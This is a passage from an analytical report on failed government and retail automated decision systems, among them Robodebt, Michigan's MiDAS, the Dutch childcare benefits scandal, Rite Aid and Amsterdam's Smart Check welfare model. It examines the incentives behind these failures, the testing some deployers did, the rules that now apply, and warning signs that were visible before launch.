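There is no sign that HMRC made this calculation, and £79,000 would hardly have mattered to it. It projected savings of £366 million over five years at a return of 14 to 1, which implies costs of about £26 million. The low cost of errors probably mattered indirectly, because nothing in HMRC's accounts drew attention to the errors. According to the National Audit Office, HMRC's performance measures concentrated on compliance results and gave little evidence of how claimants fared.

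### Michigan's penalty fund

In Michigan, fraud findings brought in money. Benefits that claimants repaid went back into the trust fund they came from, but penalties and interest went into a separate Penalty and Interest Account. *Contingent Fund, Penalty and Interest Account* (Gielczyk, 2019) explains that the unemployment agency administers this account. The money could pay for running the unemployment program and for job training.

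Kohl's *Automated Stategraft* reports that the account grew from $3 million to more than $69 million about a year after MiDAS began. The Michigan League for Public Policy, an advocacy group, gives $3.1 million for 2011 and $154.7 million for 2016. These figures are compatible, since they cover different years. Lawmakers took $10 million from the account to cover a budget shortfall, and the state House later proposed spending $51.7 million on job training, about twice what the governor had asked for. The League called this a "perverse incentive to collect as much in penalties as possible".

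The League also says that false fraud findings produced most of the growth, but the refunds do not support this. The agency agreed to refund $20.8 million after its full review, about a seventh of the fund's increase between 2011 and 2016. The fund also receives penalties from employers and from claimants whose fraud findings stood, and the agency had often collected none of the penalty from the people it wrongly accused. The refunds may understate the problem, because Kohl, who has represented some of these claimants, says the agency still collects from people who missed the deadline to appeal. Still, the fund is better evidence that the agency had a conflict of interest than that false accusations produced most of the growth.

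No document shows that an official chose to accuse innocent people for the money. The incentive would have worked without such a choice, because a rising balance gave nobody at the agency a reason to ask what was wrong. Kohl quotes the vendor as recalling that officials came to it only after the newspapers had made MiDAS a big enough issue, and said, "I guess maybe you should turn it off now."

### Savings that were already in the budget

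Australia's government included expected savings from Robodebt in its May 2015 budget, before the scheme had collected anything, and later expansions added more. By the end the government had budgeted for A$4.772 billion in savings over eight financial years, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). The scheme saved an estimated A$406 million and cost A$971 million to run, suspend and wind up, a net loss of A$565 million.

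The forecast rested on a mistake about the base rate. The Department of Human Services, which ran the benefits system, had found 866,857 mismatches with tax data for three past years and assumed that they meant a great deal of unpaid debt. A mismatch does not necessarily mean that someone owes money. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme also points out that staff had already reviewed about 20,000 files by hand for each of those years, choosing the ones most likely to show an overpayment. They had probably recovered most of the money. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 letters a week.

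Once the savings were in the budget, a safeguard took staff time and also removed debts that the government was counting on. Under the old procedure, a compliance officer checked the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for detailed pay records. Restoring this procedure would have caught many false debts and ruined the savings forecast. The department left the compliance division's phone number out of its letters, to push people into replying online.

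The government eventually paid heavily for its errors, through refunds and two class-action settlements. But it paid years later, and the money did not come from the budgets of the people who had made the decisions. The incentive argument therefore applies better to individual decision-makers than to organizations. A minister or senior official gains immediately from a promised saving, and may have changed jobs before the errors cost the government anything.

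### What happened to the warnings about Robodebt

The government had plenty of chances to find out that Robodebt was unlawful and inaccurate. The Department of Human Services designed and ran the scheme, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for the law and policy behind it.

| Date | Warning | What the departments did |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Human Services' own analysis found that just over 95% of debts based on averaging differed from the amount calculated by hand | Human Services went on developing the proposal |
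| November 2014 | Lawyers and policy staff at Social Services advised that averaging did not fit the law | Social Services raised the problem in January 2015, and Human Services deleted mentions of averaging from its drafts |
| 2015 | About 60% of people in a pilot did not respond to the department | Staff drafted a briefing for the head of Human Services, but a manager stopped it |
| 2016 to January 2017 | Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, reported that staff lacked the information to calculate debts properly | Her concerns went up to the head of the department, who did not engage with them |
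| March 2017 | A tribunal ruled that averaging was unlawful | Human Services did not appeal and kept averaging |
| Mid-2017 | The consultancy PwC had almost finished a critical report | Human Services never took delivery of it |
| August 2018 | The law firm Clayton Utz advised that averaging was not permissible | Social Services paid the bill and left the advice in draft |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, gave similar advice | The government stopped raising debts from averages alone in November |

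The 95% figure measures how often the averaged amount was wrong but not the size of the errors, some of which may have been small. Still, few deployers in this history had such a clear measurement before launch.

The most consequential warning disappeared as the robodebt proposal was drafted. An email from November 2014, quoted in The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*, called the proposal "flawed" because the law required officials to assess income fortnight by fortnight. LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, says there is no evidence that this advice reached Human Services at the time. But Social Services repeated its concerns in January 2015, and a manager at Human Services forwarded them to two colleagues with the instruction "DO NOT FORWARD." In February, Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, signed a document stating that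 the law would have to change. When the proposal reached Cabinet in March, it stated that no new law was needed and that the way of assessing income would stay the same. Any change in the law would have had to apply retrospectively and would certainly have met opposition in parliament.

Losing at the tribunal did not force Human Services to change its method. After each loss, it recalculated that one debt from other evidence, as the tribunal had directed, and carried on as before. An appeal would have put the legality of the whole method before a higher level of the tribunal. First-level rulings were not published, so other claimants could not cite them. The rulings also went unheeded partly because neither department had a system for spotting important ones. When a recipient, Madeleine Masterton, took her case to the Federal Court in February 2019, Human Services recalculated her debt within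 days and later tried to end the case without a ruling on averaging.

The government's decision to persist in early 2017 did the most damage. By then newspapers were full of reports of false debts, and the country's main welfare organization had explained to the minister why averaging produced them. The acting head of Human Services asked for legal advice on January 6. The royal commission found that the permanent head, Kathryn Campbell, had staff stop work on the advice because the Ombudsman might learn that the scheme was unlawful. The government paused some reviews, improved the website, renamed the program and required a manual step before raising a debt based on averaging. But it kept using averaging, and people still had to disprove their debts. By July 2017 the minister for human services, Alan Tudge, knew that at least two people had died by suicide and that their families partly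 blamed the scheme.

Most of the people in the scheme came after this point. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) counts 220,439 reviews in the first online version and 928,751 in the two that followed, or 81% of the total. (These are reviews, and some of them did not end in a debt.)

The Ombudsman's investigation could have ended Robodebt in 2017, but it made the scheme easier to defend. Social Services at first withheld its 2014 legal advice and instead supplied a new opinion that allowed averaging "as a last resort" when someone did not reply. When the Ombudsman pressed for the older advice, officials handed it over but falsely said that the scheme had changed since. The Ombudsman concluded that the system raised accurate debts based on the information available, and ministers quoted the report for the next two years as proof that Robodebt was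 sound.

### Who answered for Robodebt

The royal commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. In March 2026, the anti-corruption commission found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, and Serena Wilson, a deputy head of Social Services, had engaged in corrupt conduct by misleading colleagues and the Ombudsman. The other four were Campbell, Morrison, Human Services' chief lawyer Annette Musolino, and Catherine Halbert, another senior official at Social Services. The anti-corruption commission found that none of these four had engaged in corrupt conduct.

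The royal commission had criticized all four severely. The anti-corruption body decided a narrower question, whether their conduct in a few specific events met the legal definition of corruption, so clearing them did not mean approving of what they did. It referred nobody for prosecution and considered the admissible evidence too weak to prove an offense beyond reasonable doubt, partly because courts cannot use key admissions from its own investigation.

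The royal commission's recommendations would make warnings harder to overlook. Departments would have to include in a budget proposal any legal advice about whether it needs a new law, and Social Services would have to finalize draft advice within three months or record why it had not. The tribunal's successor would publish its important first-level rulings on benefits. The government accepted every numbered recommendation, at least in principle, but refused to repeal the exemption that keeps Cabinet documents out of freedom-of-information requests. Outsiders will therefore still find it hard to check what ministers knew when they approved a scheme.

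### The Dutch memo

Sandra Palmen, a senior legal adviser in the Dutch tax authority's benefits division, gave a similar warning in March 2017. In a memo about parents who had used one childcare agency suspected of fraud, she concluded that the tax authority had acted wrongly when it stopped their benefits, and she advised it to compensate them. Managers set the memo aside. That August, the National Ombudsman also recommended compensation for the more than 200 families. In November 2019 an outside committee criticized the tax authority's treatment of the parents, and only then did the government agree to pay.

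The memo dealt with the treatment of families at one agency, not the risk model, so acting on it would not have fixed the whole system. But it would have forced the tax authority to ask how many other parents it had treated the same way. As in Australia, the warning came from an employee whose job was to know the law, and ignoring it harmed people outside the organization.

Political accountability went slightly further in the Netherlands than in Australia. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned over the affair, but he also led the next cabinet. Prosecutors decided in January 2021 not to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority.

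### Did officials get used to it, get stuck in it, or want it?

Incentives explain why an organization doesn't look for errors, but they don't explain as well why people carry on after someone has shown them the errors. Researchers and critics offer three explanations for this, and the records should contain different things depending on which is right.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term normalization of deviance in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986. Engineers had found damage to rubber seals in the booster rockets after earlier flights. Because those shuttles came back safely, the engineers gradually accepted damage that the design was never meant to allow. In Vaughan's account, they followed their organization's rules and did not think they were doing anything wrong.

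Normalization may describe some of the staff who ran Robodebt, but not the managers who hid how it worked. Human Services had long used averaging, but rarely, usually with the person's agreement and alongside other evidence. Two of the officials who designed the scheme, neither a lawyer, said they saw no conflict with the law because the department had "always" used averaging to calculate debts. Staff treated each tribunal loss as a routine correction. But Robodebt went from occasional to mass averaging in one step, and lawyers objected before it started. Officials also removed the word "averaging" from their drafts, which people rarely do with a practice they consider normal.

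Escalation of commitment is people's tendency to put more into a failing course of action because they are responsible for it. In a 1976 experiment by the psychologist Barry Staw, business students divided research money between parts of an imaginary company. Students whose own first choice had turned out badly gave it more money in the second round than students who had inherited the same bad choice.

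This fits the events of 2017 well. Tudge had praised the system in public, and the royal commission concluded that he made improvements largely to save face. If commitment to an earlier decision was the problem, a newcomer should have found it easier to stop. The appointment of Renée Leon, who had not helped create Robodebt, as head of Human Services in September 2017 is a partial test. When she asked about one tribunal loss, "Did we make an error?", Musolino told her the department had not. The royal commission reasoned that candid advice would have raised the question of why Musolino had not given it a year earlier. Leon later persuaded the Ombudsman to drop a section on legality from a report. But she was also the first to take steps to end the scheme, according to a passage of the royal commission's report quoted by Shorten, a minister in the next government. Escalation can't explain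 the decisions of 2014 and early 2015, because there was not yet a failing scheme to defend.

The remaining explanation is that the government intended the policy to be harsh. In January 2015 Morrison called himself a "strong welfare cop on the beat". In December 2016 Tudge warned benefit recipients on television that "you may end up in prison". In June 2018 Tudge's successor approved a plan to stop people with debts from leaving the country and added, "We can go harder with this measure." The government also responded to critics by giving the media information about recipients who had complained. Blix and Glimmer consider it a sign of intent when an institution knows of a mistake and declines to correct it, as the government did with Robodebt from early 2017 on.

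The *Government Response* concludes that Robodebt "was not an innocent mistake". The ministers who signed its foreword were political opponents of those they blamed, but the record supports them about the later years. It does not show that the government set out to bill people who owed nothing. Cabinet members who relied on the proposal had been told that the way income was assessed would not change, so they can hardly have intended what followed. Ministers wanted to be tough on cheats and talked as if cheating were common, although the royal commission heard that fraud was minuscule. That belief made false debts seem an acceptable side effect of catching cheats. It kept k low in the inequality, because a minister who calls benefit recipients cheats loses few votes when some of them complain.

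Policy intent explains more in the Netherlands and Michigan, where the harshest features were official rules. The Dutch authorities openly applied the all-or-nothing recovery rule for years. Michigan's fourfold penalty was in state law, though the state has since cut it to an amount equal to the benefits. In both places, the severity of the harm from an error depended on the rule, while the flagging and lack of review affected how many people were harmed.

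### Where lack of capacity explains more

None of these explanations fits HMRC well. Its first rollout lasted about three months, too short for staff to get used to a growing problem, and managers paused new enquiries once complaints mounted. HMRC went without the payroll check because it was short of experienced staff, not because it wanted to be harsh. Even the 14-page letter looks more like neglect than hostility, since HMRC did not use the customer service specialists it had who could have improved it.

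Lack of capacity also explains some of Robodebt's failures. Human Services launched the online system without testing its screens on users. The software sometimes treated two versions of an employer's name as different companies and counted the income twice. Staff with reservations about the untested proposal felt they had no time to resolve them. More time and better engineers would have fixed these faults, but they would not have fixed the use of averaging. The government already had the capacity to recognize that problem, because its own lawyers had identified it and its own analysis had measured it.

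The clearest difference between the cases is how long each organization carried on after it had good reason to know its system was making errors. HMRC changed course within a few weeks. The Dutch government took more than two and a half years after Palmen's memo to agree to compensation, and the Australian government took almost three years after the public outcry to stop averaging. A shortage of staff or skill can explain a bad launch and a few weeks of confusion, but it is a poor explanation once an organization has the answer in writing and works to keep it from others.

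## What has made organizations test first and add safeguards?

Some deployers have tested their own systems for errors and shown outsiders the results. Foodstuffs North Island did this in 2024 with face recognition in its New Zealand supermarkets, and Amsterdam did it in 2023 with a machine learning model that screened welfare applications. A regulator gave Foodstuffs qualified approval, while Amsterdam gave up its model. Both acted under outside pressure, which raises the question of whether a law could make other deployers test too.

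### The Foodstuffs trial

Foodstuffs used face recognition for years before testing it. In November 2022, Consumer NZ revealed that 29 Foodstuffs stores had the technology. New Zealand's deputy privacy commissioner then said her office would not want a nationwide rollout without a trial of whether the technology made people safer. Her office recommended such a trial, and Foodstuffs ran it in 25 stores.

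Each store kept its own watchlist and did not share it with the others. Staff could add people only for seriously harmful behaviour, particularly violent offenders, and could not add anyone under 18 or anyone they thought vulnerable. After an alert, two trained employees had to confirm the match before anyone acted on it. Foodstuffs designed these safeguards with feedback from the Office of the Privacy Commissioner, whose staff visited ten of the stores. Foodstuffs also paid an analytics firm, Scarlatti, to evaluate the results.

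Scarlatti estimated that face recognition had reduced serious harmful behavior by about 16% and prevented about 100 incidents, according to RNZ (2024), the national public broadcaster. This implies that the 25 stores would otherwise have had about 625 incidents. But Consumer NZ had noted that Foodstuffs reported only 130 cases of assault or abuse across all 320 of its stores in an earlier six months. The two totals don't necessarily conflict, because Scarlatti also counted disorderly conduct and staff may record more than usual during a trial. Still, the gap between them makes it hard to check the 16% against the company's ordinary records.

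The comparison group was a bigger problem. Scarlatti had planned to compare stores with and without face recognition, but the stores without it lost interest and reported less and less. The evaluation then relied on how outcomes changed over time, according to Sagen's account of the inquiry's full report. But Foodstuffs North Island announced that retail crime had fallen by 8% in a quarter across all its stores, most of which had no face recognition. If the evaluators did not fully adjust for that decline, they credited the technology with some of it.

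During the trial, staff approached nine misidentified people and asked two of them to leave, according to an RNZ report republished in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *New Zealand privacy inquiry into supermarket use of facial recognition technology*. Staff approached about half of the people flagged, so roughly one in 97 of those approached was the wrong person, a higher error rate than the one in 175 implied by the company's early figures. A supermarket in Rotorua ejected a Māori woman even though she had shown identification, and she took her case to a human rights tribunal.

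The inquiry estimated that the two-person check failed up to 13 times. Counting every unclear record as a failure would raise that maximum to 117. If Scarlatti's estimate is right, the system prevented about 11 serious incidents for each person staff approached by mistake. Many shoppers would accept that ratio, but might not if the mistakes fell mainly on one ethnic group. Foodstuffs did not record the ethnicity of the people it misidentified, so nobody can tell whether they did.

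The trial also exposed faults that Foodstuffs could have found earlier. The inquiry said the company should have checked its watchlists for poor pictures before the trial began, and listed its failure to do so as one of four causes of a serious misidentification. Simpson Grierson's *Facing the future* reports that Foodstuffs raised the similarity score required for an alert from 90% to 92.5% after two misidentifications.

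In June 2025 the regulator found that the trial had complied with the Privacy Act. It judged the privacy intrusion high, because the cameras scanned every customer, but considered the safeguards sufficient. Before using the system permanently, Foodstuffs had to consider raising the threshold again and keep minor offenders such as ordinary shoplifters off its watchlists. The regulator also expected it to monitor whether skin tone affected accuracy. The Privacy Commissioner advised treating the results with "a degree of caution".

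Sagen objects that the regulator had a stake in the trial's success because it had proposed the trial and helped shape it. That is a fair concern, and Scarlatti also had a paying client to please. But the inquiry published enough detail for critics to recount the failures and discover that the comparison group had broken down, whereas Rite Aid's customers had no such information.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

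When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker decides whether the application needs investigation. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit the applicant's home, and in more than half of cases they find nothing wrong. In 2019, the city began designing Smart Check to take over the caseworker's decision about whether to investigate. The city hoped for fewer investigations, with a larger share of them justified.

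Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the model and its errors. The city gave the journalists its code but could not legally share applicants' records, so it ran their tests and sent back totals. The city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results, but the differences did not change the findings.

Smart Check used 15 features of an application, such as the applicant's assets and earlier benefits. It left out nationality, gender and age. The model was an explainable boosting machine, which learns a separate curve for each feature. In its basic form, the score is

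score = σ(b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₅(x₁₅)),

where x₁ to x₁₅ are the applicant's values, each f is the curve for one feature, b is a constant, and σ converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1. An official can therefore see how much each feature added to a score. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, then ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. It had experts reinvestigate the applications the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The first version of the model treated people with and without Dutch nationality quite differently.

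| First version of Smart Check | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False-positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

By the first three measures the model was harsher on non-Dutch applicants, but in the last row it was harsher on Dutch ones. The measures disagree because the base rates differ. The table implies that about 60% of the non-Dutch applications and 47% of the Dutch ones in these data deserved investigation. Rearranging Bayes' rule shows the connection:

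f = s × (p ÷ (1 − p)) × ((1 − P) ÷ P),

where f is the false-positive rate, s the hit rate, p the base rate and P the precision. If two groups have different base rates but the same hit rate and precision, their false-positive rates must differ, so no adjustment can make an imperfect model equal on all these measures. The city chose to equalize the second row, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

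The gap was wider between applicants with Western and non-Western nationalities, and the city tried to close it by reweighting the training data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 of 100 non-Western applicants and 40 of 100 Western ones deserved investigation. The city can count each of the 60 as 0.83 of a case and each of the other 40 non-Western applicants as 1.25. In the Western group, it counts each of the 40 who deserved investigation as 1.25 and each of the other 60 as 0.83. Each group then counts as about 50 cases that deserved investigation and 50 that didn't, so features that only reveal nationality no longer help the model predict who deserves investigation. After the real reweighting, the two groups had almost the same share of wrongly flagged applicants.

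Amsterdam also measured its caseworkers' performance, which few deployers do. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. In internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than the caseworkers, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

Then the city ran a live pilot on nearly 1,600 applications in 2023. One employee checked each flag, a second investigated, and a third made the final decision, according to the Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, the model's entry in a public register. The model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than others. It also flagged more people for investigation than caseworkers had, and was hardly better at choosing whom to investigate.

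The model probably flagged too many people because more than half of its training cases deserved investigation, while caseworkers ordinarily flagged only about 7% of people. If 7% was the true base rate and nothing else differed, an applicant with a score of 0.56 had only about a 9% chance of deserving investigation. For an applicant at the threshold to have a 56% chance, the city would have had to set the threshold at about 0.94. Lighthouse Reports agrees that the threshold was too low and says the city could easily have raised it.

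The reversed bias is harder to explain, and part of it may have been due to chance. Suppose the model wrongly flagged 15% of the 1,600 applicants, or 240 people, and half of all applicants were women. If it wrongly flagged 22% more women than men, that would be about 132 women and 108 men. A gap at least that wide would appear by chance about one time in eight even if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag either sex. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another year of testing. But the city could not show that the model was fair, and any further testing would have exposed real applicants to needless investigations.

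In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. The city went back to using its caseworkers, whose bias it had measured. The city promised a report on that bias but has postponed it several times. Stopping the pilot protected applicants from a model that had failed its test, but it did not make the old process any fairer.

### What pushed them to test?

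Foodstuffs wanted to expand, and a regulator asked for evidence first. Amsterdam had watched the childcare benefits scandal bring down a government. Harry Bodaar, the city's welfare policy adviser, said, "We've learned from the things that happened before us." Groot Wassink told the council that he would have found it "very difficult to justify" a pilot with enormous bias, and that other parties would rightly have criticized him. The scandal had raised k in the earlier inequality, the penalty an official expected for an error. HMRC's second rollout was also more cautious after a scandal of its own.

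A nearby scandal is not enough to make an organization test its system. Rotterdam, in the same country as Amsterdam, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to check whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. France's social security agency had never audited its model for bias either. Amsterdam also had data scientists, several years to work, and a publicly stated aim of fairness that would have made a bad result embarrassing to ignore.

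The people most likely to be flagged had less influence. A council of benefit recipients and their advocates persuaded the city to drop some variables, including age, but the city carried on when the council called for an end to the project in March 2022. The council argued that screening everyone was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The consultants and privacy bodies who approved the project apparently did not find this argument decisive.

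Two cases are too few to show how often outside pressure works. They are known largely because both deployers gave outsiders access, and a company that tests a system privately and abandons it leaves no public record. But in both cases someone outside the project could impose consequences for going ahead without evidence, and rules can do the same before anyone is hurt.

### Would the rules have forced a test?

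Four sets of rules now ask some deployers for evidence or safeguards. They differ most in whom they cover.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FTC order | Rite Aid | In force, with face recognition banned in its stores until about 2029 |
| US memo on "high-impact" AI | Federal agencies | Compliance deadline passed on April 3, 2026 |
| EU AI Act | Suppliers and deployers of high-risk AI | High-risk duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
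| New Zealand's biometrics code | Organizations that use automated biometric systems | Fully in force since August 3, 2026 |

The FTC's final *Decision and Order* requires almost exactly the test that Rite Aid allegedly skipped. The company may not use face recognition in its stores for five years. After that, it must test any such system before launch, under conditions that closely match real use. The test must account for the employees who act on the alerts, so Rite Aid cannot test the software alone and blame later mistakes on its staff. Rite Aid must also check the results against other evidence, such as identity documents, and look for differences by race, sex and age.

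The order also requires Rite Aid to record whether each alert was right, review its watchlist at least monthly, and remove any image behind two or more wrong alerts. Under these rules, Rite Aid would have caught the Bronx image that kept setting off alerts in Los Angeles. The company may not use a system without sound scientific evidence that it is likely to be accurate.

But the order came after the harm and binds only one company. Rite Aid closed its last stores in October 2025, so there will probably never be evidence of how well the order's testing requirements work. Other retailers can read the order as a sign of what the FTC considers reasonable, although a settlement creates no binding precedent.

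*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a memo from the White House budget office (OMB), sets minimum practices for US federal agencies using AI that could seriously affect people. Agencies must test these systems before launch, assess their impact, monitor them, train staff and offer a way to appeal. They must stop using systems that don't comply. The memo applies only to federal agencies, so it doesn't cover Michigan's unemployment agency, which belongs to the state, or most police forces, which are local.

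The memo also allows exemptions for small, short pilots that the agency's chief AI officer certifies, according to Mondaq's *White House memorandum elaborates on prior executive order*. The limits on size and length matter, because Rite Aid called an eight-year program a pilot. Even in exempt pilots, agencies have to apply the minimum practices where practicable.

Early compliance was uneven. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop contacted 28 agencies in the weeks around the deadline. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in all nine compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact systems, and had retired four others or moved them back to development. NASA said its one high-impact system had the proper safeguards, but its inventory listed an independent review as unfinished. The Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of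 Energy had reclassified systems as not high-impact, which exempted them.

Some of this may be sensible, since one of the tools the Energy Department reclassified was Copilot for Microsoft 365, an office assistant. But the Department of Homeland Security had published no update. Its agents use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and identify them by face recognition, and a mistake there could have far worse consequences than one in a shop.

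**The EU AI Act** divides duties between the provider, who develops a system, and the deployer, who uses it. High-risk systems include those that help decide who gets public benefits and those that identify people remotely by their faces. The provider must test a high-risk system against measures and thresholds set in advance, and state its accuracy in the instructions. The deployer must follow those instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and suspend it if it appears dangerous. For remote face recognition, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it, as they did at Foodstuffs.

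A shop that bought face recognition would therefore get test results from its supplier. Rite Aid allegedly never asked for any. But the deployer's duties do not clearly require the shop to measure errors on its own customers before launch. Public bodies must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before launch, but they can do that without measuring an error rate. Amsterdam would have faced stricter duties because it built its own model, so it would have counted as the provider too. The same is probably true of the Dutch tax authority.

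These duties have not begun, so there is no evidence of compliance yet. An amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as benefits and face recognition, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

**New Zealand's biometrics code.** The code comes closest to a general duty to check whether a system works. The regulator issued it in July 2025 and gave organizations already using biometrics until August 2026 to comply, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Biometric Processing Privacy Code*. An organization must show that its system achieves its purpose and that a less intrusive method would not work as well, as Russell McVeagh's *New biometrics code to come into effect in November 2025* explains. Foodstuffs could not have shown either in 2018, because it kept no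 record of results.

An organization can't prove that a system is effective before using it, so the code lets it run a trial first and postpone both parts of that test. It still needs safeguards from the start and reasonable grounds to believe that the trial is proportionate, a threshold that depends on the circumstances, according to HGM Legal's *Biometric Processing Privacy Code 2025 introduced to New Zealand*. This is practical, but it lets an organization first measure errors on real customers. An effective system can also be inaccurate. It could reduce violence while accusing many innocent people, and only the safeguards and the judgment of proportionality would protect them.

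Woolworths, New Zealand's other big supermarket group, is an early example of the code in practice. In 2026 it compared systems from four suppliers in a support office, away from customers, and then began a trial in two Auckland stores, according to News Wire's *Woolworths trials facial recognition in Auckland supermarkets* (2026). Testing in an office helps a buyer choose a supplier, but it can't measure how rare listed offenders are among shoppers. Woolworths has not announced how long the trial will last. The code requires it to tell customers, according to MinterEllison's *Biometric Processing Privacy Code now in force*, and it may be doing so on signs in the stores.

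Rules like these four would not have covered the other benefits agencies' systems, even if they had been in force. Robodebt, MiDAS and HMRC's travel-data exercise used no biometrics and applied rules that people had written. The AI Act's preamble excludes such software from its definition of AI, and the US memo covers only AI. A law meant to prevent another Robodebt would have to apply according to what a system does to people, whatever technology it uses.

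### Tests or paperwork?

One objection to these duties is that deployers will produce documents instead of better systems. The US memo itself tells agencies to avoid "the creation of additional bureaucracy", according to ML Strategies (2025). An agency can fill in a compliance field about testing even if its test was poor.

Amsterdam is better evidence for the objection. The city completed data protection and human rights assessments. Its data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, said it had used "all the tools in the responsible-AI tool kit" and gone ahead with a fundamentally bad idea anyway. In September 2025, almost two years after the pilot ended, the public register still described the model as better than staff at picking out applications for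 investigation. It listed the model as out of use but did not mention that the pilot had contradicted that description.

Smart Check ended because the city counted its wrong flags for each group during live use and acted on the results. The same kind of measurement had exposed bias in the first version. Rules are therefore more likely to work if they require deployers to measure the error rate on their own cases and decide what to do if it is too high, as the FTC order does. An impact assessment can help a deployer decide what to measure, but it can't replace the measurement.

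Another objection is that requiring tests will deter organizations from deploying useful systems. Amsterdam estimated that it spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. It had expected the model to save €2.4 million a year, so the whole project, including development, cost less than three months of projected savings. A small town would find that sum harder to justify. Regulators can require less testing when less is at stake, and New Zealand's regulator does not expect every organization to run a trial like the one at Foodstuffs, according to Warner in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*.

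Duties that apply only to AI can also make organizations more likely to choose an untested human process. Amsterdam measured its caseworkers' bias but, as the AI ethics consultant Jiahao Chen pointed out, made no systematic attempt to correct it.

There is little sign so far that New Zealand's code has deterred retailers from using face recognition. By June 2026 the hardware chain Bunnings was using it in 32 North Island stores, according to Local Matters' *Facial recognition rollout reaches Mangawhai* (2026). It is less clear whether anyone checks that retailers comply. In September 2026 the regulator was still writing its detailed guidance on face recognition for shops, with no release date, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *How retailers can protect personal information* (2026).

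## Which precursors were visible before launch, and how well do they predict failure?

A regulator that can't inspect every shop and benefits office has to choose which deployments to examine, preferably before anyone gets hurt. Precursors could help it choose, but only if an outsider can check them. Two inspectors who read the same contract should agree on whether it disclaims accuracy, but they could easily disagree about whether an organization has a "poor safety culture". The ten precursors below come from the failed deployments in this history, and an outsider could check each one by reading a particular document.

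| Precursor | Present if | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| No local false-alarm test | Nobody has measured how often flags are wrong among the deployer's own cases | Pilot or test report |
| Accuracy disclaimed | The vendor refuses to vouch for the product's accuracy | Supply contract |
| Savings booked early | A budget commits money or counts savings before a trial has finished | Budget papers, funding bid |
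| Safeguard dropped | The rollout lacks a check that the pilot or the old procedure included | Pilot plan, read beside the rollout procedure |
| Penalty before review | People can lose money or access before any human review | Staff instructions, notice letter |
| Risk list limited to publicity | The listed risks include bad press but no harm to the people flagged | Business case, risk register |
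| No accountable owner | No named person has to approve changes and can halt the system | Approval papers |
| No outcome tracking or stopping rule | The plan has no way to record whether flags were right and no error level at which to stop | Monitoring plan |
| Hard to contest | An innocent person needs extensive evidence, a very quick reply, or facts that the deployer withholds | Notice letter, appeal rules |
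| Secrecy | The deployer hides the system, or the rule behind it, from the people it affects | Public register, shop signs, staff instructions |

Most of these documents are internal, so a regulator with legal powers could use the list more easily than a journalist could. Even an official body may not see the right document in time. HMRC needed approval from a cross-government board, co-chaired by the Cabinet Office and the Treasury, to share travel data on a larger scale. According to the National Audit Office, HMRC took its proposal to the board in June 2025, a month after its staff had decided to drop the payroll check, and got final approval in July without mentioning the change. HMRC regarded the check as an internal matter, and no rule required it to report changes made after the pilot. The board now asks organizations once a year to declare such changes, but that could still be too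 late, because HMRC opened all 23,794 enquiries in about three months.

### How the cases score

In the next table, "before" means that the precursor was present and papers or decisions from before the full launch would have revealed it. "After" means that it was present but came to light only later. A question mark means that the point is not established, though other records may well settle it. The Rite Aid entries rest on the FTC's allegations. Only the Dutch and Amsterdam systems and the face recognition used machine learning. The table omits the police forecasts because a forecast does not itself impose a penalty that anyone could review or contest.

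| Precursor | Rite Aid | Michigan | Robodebt | Dutch benefits | HMRC, first rollout | Foodstuffs trial | Amsterdam pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No local false-alarm test | Before | ? | No | ? | No | No | No |
| Accuracy disclaimed | Before | ? | n/a | ? | n/a | ? | n/a |
| Savings booked early | ? | ? | Before | ? | Before | ? | ? |
| Safeguard dropped | ? | Before | Before | ? | Before | No | No |
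| Penalty before review | Before | Before | Before | No | Before | No | No |
| Risk list limited to publicity | Before | ? | ? | ? | No | No | No |
| No accountable owner | ? | ? | ? | ? | After | ? | No |
| No outcome tracking or stopping rule | Before | ? | ? | ? | No | No | No |
| Hard to contest | Before | Before | Before | Before | Before | ? | ? |
| Secrecy | Before | ? | Before | ? | ? | No | No |

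Across the five failed deployments, 21 of the 50 entries are present and five are absent. No precursor is clearly present in the Foodstuffs or Amsterdam columns. All but one of the 21 could have been known before launch. The exception is HMRC's lack of an owner, which its internal auditors identified in December 2025, although asking in July who was in charge would have revealed it.

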